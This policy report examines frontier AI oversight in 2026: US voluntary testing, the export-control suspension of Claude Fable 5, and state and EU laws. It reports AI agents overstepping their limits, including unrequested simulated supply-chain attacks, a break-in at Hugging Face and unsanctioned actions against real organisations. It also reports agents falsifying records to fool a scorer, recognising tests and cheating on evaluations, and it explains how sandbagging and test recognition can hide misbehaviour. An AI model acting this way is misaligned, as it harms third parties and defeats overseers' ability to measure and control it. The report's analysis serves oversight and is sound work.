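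Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent for the true success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap as large as six successes against three more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

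A model can improve between versions that share a name, which complicates pre-release testing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that later versions of one model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best systems can do. A government that tests an early version may therefore approve a weaker model than the one customers receive.

The ranges lack active defenders and give the model network access from the start, so they are easier to attack than a well-run company. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access, but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones.

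AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete with 80 percent reliability. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The size of the gap is uncertain because the longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A fixed test such as the NSA's benchmark will presumably also become too easy.

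In September AISI tested what a model would do without being asked. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The attacks were all simulated, nobody had requested them, and their targets lay outside the task. The Next Web reported that Astra carried out these attacks in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026).

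AISI was testing a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so customers should see the behaviour less often. A scenario that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave also cannot show how often such opportunities arise in ordinary work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a separate simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra looked safer than its predecessor in that simulation but considerably more dangerous in AISI's testing. Both results may be correct, but a developer that published only the larger simulation would have given a misleadingly reassuring picture, which is a good reason to have an outside body choose some of the tests.

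### Limits of the American scheme

The most obvious weakness is that a developer can decline to be tested, and one that expects a bad result has the most reason to do so. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or if the review is too short to reveal the risks. AISI also depends on developers' cooperation and has no power to forbid a release.

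Although the scheme is voluntary, developers may find it hard to refuse. Companies that want government contracts have seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The Next Web argues that the classified benchmark, undisclosed thresholds and 30-day window amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. The order expressly creates no rights enforceable in court. The scheme may therefore put pressure on developers without giving them any of the protections that a licensing law would normally include, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

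The order also covers only cyber capability. A model could fall below the threshold and still be unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon. CAISI's separate agreements partly fill this gap by covering biological and chemical risks, but they are also voluntary. A capability threshold also does not measure the tendency to misbehave that AISI found in Astra. Two models with the same cyber score could behave very differently when a task gives them a chance to exceed their instructions.

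Testing becomes less reliable if models can tell they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. In July AISI reported that it found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

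Suppose a model breaks its instructions in a proportion *p* of the runs it takes to be real, and never in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises a proportion *r* of the tests, the testers will observe a rate of

p × (1 − r).

With a true rate of 20 percent, testers would see 10 percent if the model recognised half the tests and 2 percent if it recognised nine-tenths. They can compare the two rates only if they know which tests it recognised. A model could also deliberately do badly on a capability test to stay below the threshold for a covered frontier model. OpenClaw's detective work shows that disguising a test is difficult, but not that frontier models routinely do either of these things.

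Testing agents also takes a lot of labour. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, points out that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake along the way. Testers have to examine every step, and there is no standard process for doing so.

CAISI is poorly equipped to test models before release. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The same sum would pay for 20 days of OpenAI's search through its own records after the July break-in. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to become director in April 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been running the centre in addition to NIST itself.

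Test results also depend on the computing budget. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt at a range, and results were still improving at that limit. A tester with a small budget will therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do. But better-funded testing has its own risks. In AISI's own incident, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

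The order's most serious gap may be its treatment of models that companies use internally. It invites developers to ask about models under development, but the 30-day window depends on a planned release. OpenAI never meant to release the research model responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in. The company could have complied fully with the order without showing that model to anyone outside.

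In October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these include confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. Either step would have helped in July, when OpenAI resumed its cyber tests too soon. These practices are voluntary too. New York launched its own testing programme with more than 80 scientists in November, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly.

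### Who checks the testers

The NSA helps set the threshold for covered models, and its director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the authority to catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the process, leaving the final decision to the agencies. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

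In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for public, standardised tests. He established the government's testing centre and now runs an AI company. Public tests would let researchers check the government's conclusions and let small developers see how their own models perform. But developers can train on public tests, as Z.ai may have done with GLM-5.2, and a detailed cyber benchmark might also help attackers.

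A government can keep its test questions secret and still publish its method, threshold and a summary of the results. NIST already runs a testbed that evaluates models on data it withholds from them. The order does not require the White House to classify the access framework, and the need to protect test questions does not explain why the White House has withheld it.

CAISI's independence is also a concern. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders could not detect softened findings while CAISI's reports stay private.

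### The case for a voluntary scheme

The best argument for the American approach is its speed. The White House completed its framework 116 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the length of task that agents can manage doubles every four months, it would nearly double in that period, but would grow 64-fold over the two years that a binding rule might take.

An incomplete testing scheme that starts early can provide more total coverage for years than a complete one that starts later. Suppose a voluntary scheme starts after four months and covers four-fifths of frontier models, while a licence starts after two years and covers all of them. By the time the licence takes effect, the voluntary scheme has provided the equivalent of 16 months of full coverage. The licence covers only a fifth more models, so it needs another 80 months to match the voluntary scheme's total.

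The calculation favors the voluntary scheme because it rests on the assumptions that every model is equally dangerous and that testing leads to fixes. If the untested fifth includes the models that most need testing, the advantage could disappear. Participants can also leave a voluntary scheme at any time.

Cooperation also helps testers because developers know their models best. A tester working with them can get versions without safeguards and help interpreting odd results. A licensing authority could demand access, but companies facing a possible refusal would have more reason to share only what the law required. Officials can also update a voluntary benchmark without formal rulemaking, which matters when new models reach near-perfect scores on a test within months.

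The government can run a voluntary scheme while Congress writes a mandatory one, and use the experience to decide what the law should require. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) sees significant institutional machinery behind the voluntary order, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Congress would need to know how the scheme has performed to build on it, but the administration has so far published almost nothing that would show this.

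## The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted a model that was already on sale, telling Anthropic that no foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of new models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known time the US has used export controls on a particular frontier model.

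### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

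On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

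The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic gave either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" without a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, used a script to query Fable 5 about once a minute and found that it stopped answering at 9:59 p.m.

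Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the two sides disputed

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, gave the administration's fullest early explanation. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or pull the model. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying that Amodei refused, so the government acted "reluctantly". In Sacks's view, the researchers had reached the abilities of a cyber weapon.

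Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed what it believed was the report in question, and described the software flaws in it as minor, already known and discoverable by other public models. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model Anthropic tested, including several less capable ones, could do the same.

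Most outsiders have had to rely on such descriptions of the report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

The evidence favours Anthropic on what the researchers obtained, but the government has a better argument about what someone might have obtained next. Anthropic itself says the model behind Fable 5's safeguards can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and a harmless result can still show that the safeguards are weak. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a universal bypass, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that every company's safeguards have narrow gaps. It argued that if a narrow gap justified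 a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

Anthropic's response to the report also seems to have mattered. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the report as isolated.

### The restored version and its terms

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the less capable Opus 4.8. Someone who keeps trying might still get through. If one attempt in 100 succeeded and attempts were independent, 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, although Anthropic's monitoring might catch the user first. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through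 lack the detail an attacker would need.

Anthropic acknowledged that the stricter classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the restored model also refused basic biology questions.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and staff and computing power to help test them. The June executive order had made early access voluntary, but Anthropic promised it while Commerce could still take its product off the market. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that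 Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, whose exact terms remain undisclosed.

The public explanation for lifting the controls was vague. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale has four criteria: how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. But developers have an incentive to score their own failures low, so a regulator would want someone else to do the scoring.

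### How a nationality rule became a general shutdown

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule exempts American citizens and lawful permanent residents, but it does cover people on work visas, such as a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

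An online service can estimate a user's location from their network address, but not their citizenship. Business customers also build models into their own products, so Anthropic may not know who is using them. To keep serving foreigners, it would have needed licences covering all of them, and it could not reliably tell which users were American. Turning the models off for everyone was the only sure way to comply that evening.

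Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letters do not need approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments. Anthropic could apply for a licence after receiving the letter, but it had no right to a hearing beforehand. The June 30 letter likewise does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal if Commerce reimposes the controls.

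The legal basis is doubtful. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which fits poorly with a rule that also covered Canadians. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

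The government could argue that access amounts to a transfer because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the machine-readable version of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework plausible on its face. If a model's answers contain information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools, those answers might count as controlled technology. That theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

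Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Courts are often reluctant to rule on an order that is no longer in force, so a power that officials use only briefly may go unreviewed for a long time.

### How well it worked as oversight

The government acted three days after Fable 5's release and the day after Amazon called. Anthropic complied within five hours of receiving the letter. Even the Pentagon had taken three days to carry out its threat to designate the company a supply-chain risk. But the speed depended on a tip from a private company. American officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release and let the launch go ahead.

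Whether the government was right to act is harder to judge. Kessler denied that the government had acted on a phone call and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have tested the old ones only after 12 June, or Anthropic may be summarising CAISI's view generously. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the evaluation. On 18 June, a bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick for his legal justification, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls*.

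Export controls are also poorly suited to domestic threats. An American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one, but the order restricted Americans in the United States only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If developers install them, the next such order may leave the model available to everyone of a permitted nationality. Export controls are even less useful against loss of control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had no foreign user, and a ban on foreign access would have let American staff continue the test.

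The order applied only to Anthropic, and an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That reason makes sense if the danger lay in the underlying model, but it is weak if the danger lay in what Amazon's researchers found, because rival models could produce the same results. The Cato Institute argues that if the government considered such restrictions legal and necessary, it should have applied them to many more models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindicating his own break with Anthropic, which made it easier to see the order as punishment.

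Other developers will probably respond to it anyway. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". One person familiar with the episode described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Unlike an ordinary licensing regime, it has no published standard companies can meet in advance.

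### Proposals for an emergency power

The argument for being able to suspend a model at once is that an attacker may exploit a real gap long before experts agree on how serious it is. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless describes the government's case as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

This is a good argument for a short suspension. Suppose, with invented figures, that suspending a model costs its users $10 million a day, and that a reported flaw has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, all of which a suspension would prevent. The expected damage is $50 million. A three-day suspension would cost less than that, at $30 million, but an 18-day suspension would cost $180 million and be justified only if the chance of damage were above 18 percent. Officials should therefore need stronger evidence to continue a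 suspension than to start one. The June letter had no deadline and applied "until further notice".

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed that such decisions rely on third-party assessment and include protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress has to supply the standards and the process. Mondaq's article, by lawyers at Mayer Brown, suggests that BIS could act more quickly under existing export law by publishing a control that states the technical thresholds that concern it. The same rule would then apply to every developer, although it would still be about foreigners.

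The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals more directly with systems that escape control. According to CyberScoop, it would let CISA order frontier developers to build in ways to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu cites the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins and argues that models become better at breaking free as they become more capable. An opinion article in CyberScoop doubts that the problem is so simple, and *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) treats the switch itself as the danger. A remote shutdown mechanism would certainly be a tempting target for hackers, particularly once hospitals or banks depended on the model, and it would do nothing about copies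 of an open-weight model.

Some critics object to the power itself. The R Street Institute called the Fable directive the mandatory preclearance that Trump's June order had disclaimed, with even less process. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that government control of releases could end up letting only a few companies release models. Kessler, the official who used the power, showed little interest in a fuller set of rules for it, telling Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

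Customers had no warning of the shutdown and no say in it. Spencer Fane advises them to write contracts that cover a sudden government shutdown and to insist that suppliers have a substitute model ready. These precautions would make a future suspension less disruptive, and so easier for a government to justify.

Allied governments lost a defensive tool along with everyone else. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, but the licence requirement covered every destination. Tech Jacks Solutions, relaying the Associated Press, reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, raised concerns about depending on so few AI suppliers. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the wider reaction. If allies respond by building their own frontier models, more of the world's developers will be outside American jurisdiction, and American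 oversight of any kind will cover less of the risk.

### Later use of the power

Commerce has not publicly announced a similar order against another model, though "is informed" letters are private and a developer might not disclose one. The threat of a second order may have made one unnecessary. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step.

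In November BIS extended export controls to another kind of remote access, Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in foreign data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had asked Congress for a statute to change that. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule formally repealed a Biden-era control on model weights that the administration had already said it would not enforce. BIS therefore has a published rule for chips but none for models. To restrict another model as it did Fable 5, it would have to write a rule or send another private letter.

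## Laws that bind developers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 offline within a day, but Anthropic could not have learned beforehand from any published rule what would trigger the order. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that specify in advance which developers are covered and what they must do. These laws mostly give the authorities information, and none requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

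### Thresholds and duties

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

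A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

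With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. California is therefore entitled to information about unreleased models, whereas the June executive order on testing mostly lets developers decide whether to share it.

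Each company largely decides what goes into its framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must address but sets no maximum level of risk. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has some reason to promise little.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that the amendments brought it much closer to California's law. They cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

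The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further than SB 53 by creating an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can write new rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers pay for the office, which could respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies most of California's text and adds a yearly audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws together a "de facto national compliance standard", since developers of frontier models will operate in all three states.

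The European threshold is ten times lower. Under the *EU AI Act*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter was drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns these duties into specific steps. A provider that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

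| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | More than 10^25 operations |
| Main documents | Risk framework; report on each new model; summaries of internal risks | Same as California | Same as California | Technical documentation; under the code, a safety report before release |
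| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
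| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement 2 August 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must also file a statement of its ownership and contacts before it operates a frontier model in the state. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, which is too small to matter to a frontier developer.

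The other American penalties are small too. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, while California's would still be $1 million per violation, or 0.005 percent of revenue. A state could collect more by proving many violations, but the publicity and discovery that come with a lawsuit are probably a bigger deterrent than the penalties.

The state laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their main civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but earned almost nothing could train a frontier model, conceal an incident and owe no civil penalty for it under these laws.

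Computing power is a convenient threshold because a company can usually work out before training whether a model will cross it. But it measures danger imperfectly, since distillation can give a model abilities that would otherwise take far more computing power to develop. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must reassess the definitions every year. It can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

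### What an Illinois auditor can see

From 2028 a large developer operating in Illinois will have to hire an outside auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that no other state requires this. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

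The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. This gives the auditor much stronger access rights than outside researchers have when a company invites them in. The company can still make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns permit. The attorney general can request the report, but the company may redact that copy too, so the state may know less about the company than its paid auditor does.

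The audit also covers only whether the company complied with the law's requirements, chiefly that it follow its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Financial audits have a similar limit, since accountants can certify that a company's accounts are accurate without judging whether its business is sound, but investors still find them useful.

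A developer also chooses its auditor and can replace it the following year, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Two California bills address the quality of auditors. SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have the state approve private organisations that certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report auditors' misconduct.

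AB 1405 and SB 813 complement the Illinois law because neither bill would by itself have forced a frontier developer to undergo an audit. AB 1405 would at least create a public record of auditors. SB 813 is riskier because, if a certificate protects a company in court, developers will look for the organisation that grants one most easily. The value of that protection therefore depends on how well the state supervises the certifiers.

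The governor of Illinois signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the first audits will begin almost 18 months later. If the length of task that AI agents can manage doubled every four months, it would grow about 22-fold in that period. Skadden reasonably sees the delay as time for developers to build compliance programmes, but the law does not prevent a company from hiring an auditor sooner.

### One intrusion under four laws

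Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue is testing an unreleased frontier model. At noon on 1 March 2027, its staff discover that an agent has left its sandbox, entered another company's server and copied some files. Nobody is hurt, and the cleanup costs $2 million.

The three states count the same four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident". Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control count only if someone is injured or dies. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, and $2 million in damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

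All three states probably require a report if the agent falsified its activity records to keep the company's monitors from detecting its exit, but none does if it only used an internet connection that someone had left open. The company could object that the definition excludes tests designed to elicit such deception, but that objection would be weak if the test was meant to measure hacking. A stronger argument would be that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk, a phrase the laws do not define.

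The same argument could have been made about the July 2026 break-in, when outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had falsified records to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time.

Whether European law applies depends on whether the model is on the European market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale. A company that never meant to release the model could therefore argue that it has no duties under the Act. However, Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* reproduces a passage calling for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, so the company probably has the better argument.

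A report is much more likely if customers in Europe can already use a version of the model. The code of practice gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Other serious harms have longer deadlines. The company would then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

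| Law | Agent used an open connection | Agent deceived the company's monitors |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Office of Emergency Services, by 16 March |
| New York | No report | Department of Financial Services, by noon on 4 March |
| Illinois | No report | Emergency management agency and attorney general, by noon on 4 March |
| EU, model never on the market | Probably no report | Probably no report |
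| EU, version already on the market | AI Office, by 6 March, if the breach is serious | AI Office, by 6 March, if the breach is serious |

The deadlines in the table apply if the company recognises on 1 March that the incident qualifies and, for the European dates, if it has signed the code.

The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally, but they exclude most incidents in which nobody is injured. The European rules cover less severe harm, but may not apply to a model until it goes on sale. An intrusion like the simpler one in the example can therefore fall outside all four laws if the company uses the model only internally.

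The definition is the problem, so a shorter deadline would not help. New York's new office might be able to fix part of this by requiring reports of lesser incidents. An employee could also report an incident. The California and Illinois laws protect staff who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law, but a single $2 million intrusion may be neither. The RAISE Act has no such protection.

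None of the three state laws requires the developer to tell the company whose server the agent entered. Other laws, such as those on personal data breaches, might require the developer to do so, depending on what was in the files.

Whether companies report borderline cases will depend partly on what they expect to happen after they report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but says this may not hold in practice. In Illinois, companies report directly to the official who can sue them. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, which should make companies somewhat more willing to file them.

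### Systems that governments build

The EU Act does not apply to AI systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under Article 2(3), this exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who builds it. The Act therefore exempts a private contractor's targeting system but covers a defence ministry's system for screening job applicants. The main reason for the exclusion is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

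The Act has no general exemption for public bodies. Its definition of a provider, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, includes any "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a system and puts it into service. A welfare agency that trained a model to find overpaid benefits would therefore be a provider. The Act also covers police systems, because its national security exemption does not extend to law enforcement.

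The EU AI Act covers only the civilian uses of systems that have both military and civilian uses. If a European army used a commercial model to choose targets, the Act would not cover that use, but the developer would still have to meet the Act's requirements for a model it also sold to the public.

The exclusion leaves national governments to supervise their own most dangerous systems. An automatic missile battery like Patriot and an intelligence agency's tool for searching the messages of its country's citizens would both be outside the Act. Other law still applies, including human rights law and the laws of war, but the AI Office would have no right to documents or incident reports. A member state can pass its own rules for such systems, and its defence ministry would then have a large say in them, as the Pentagon already does with its directive on autonomous weapons.

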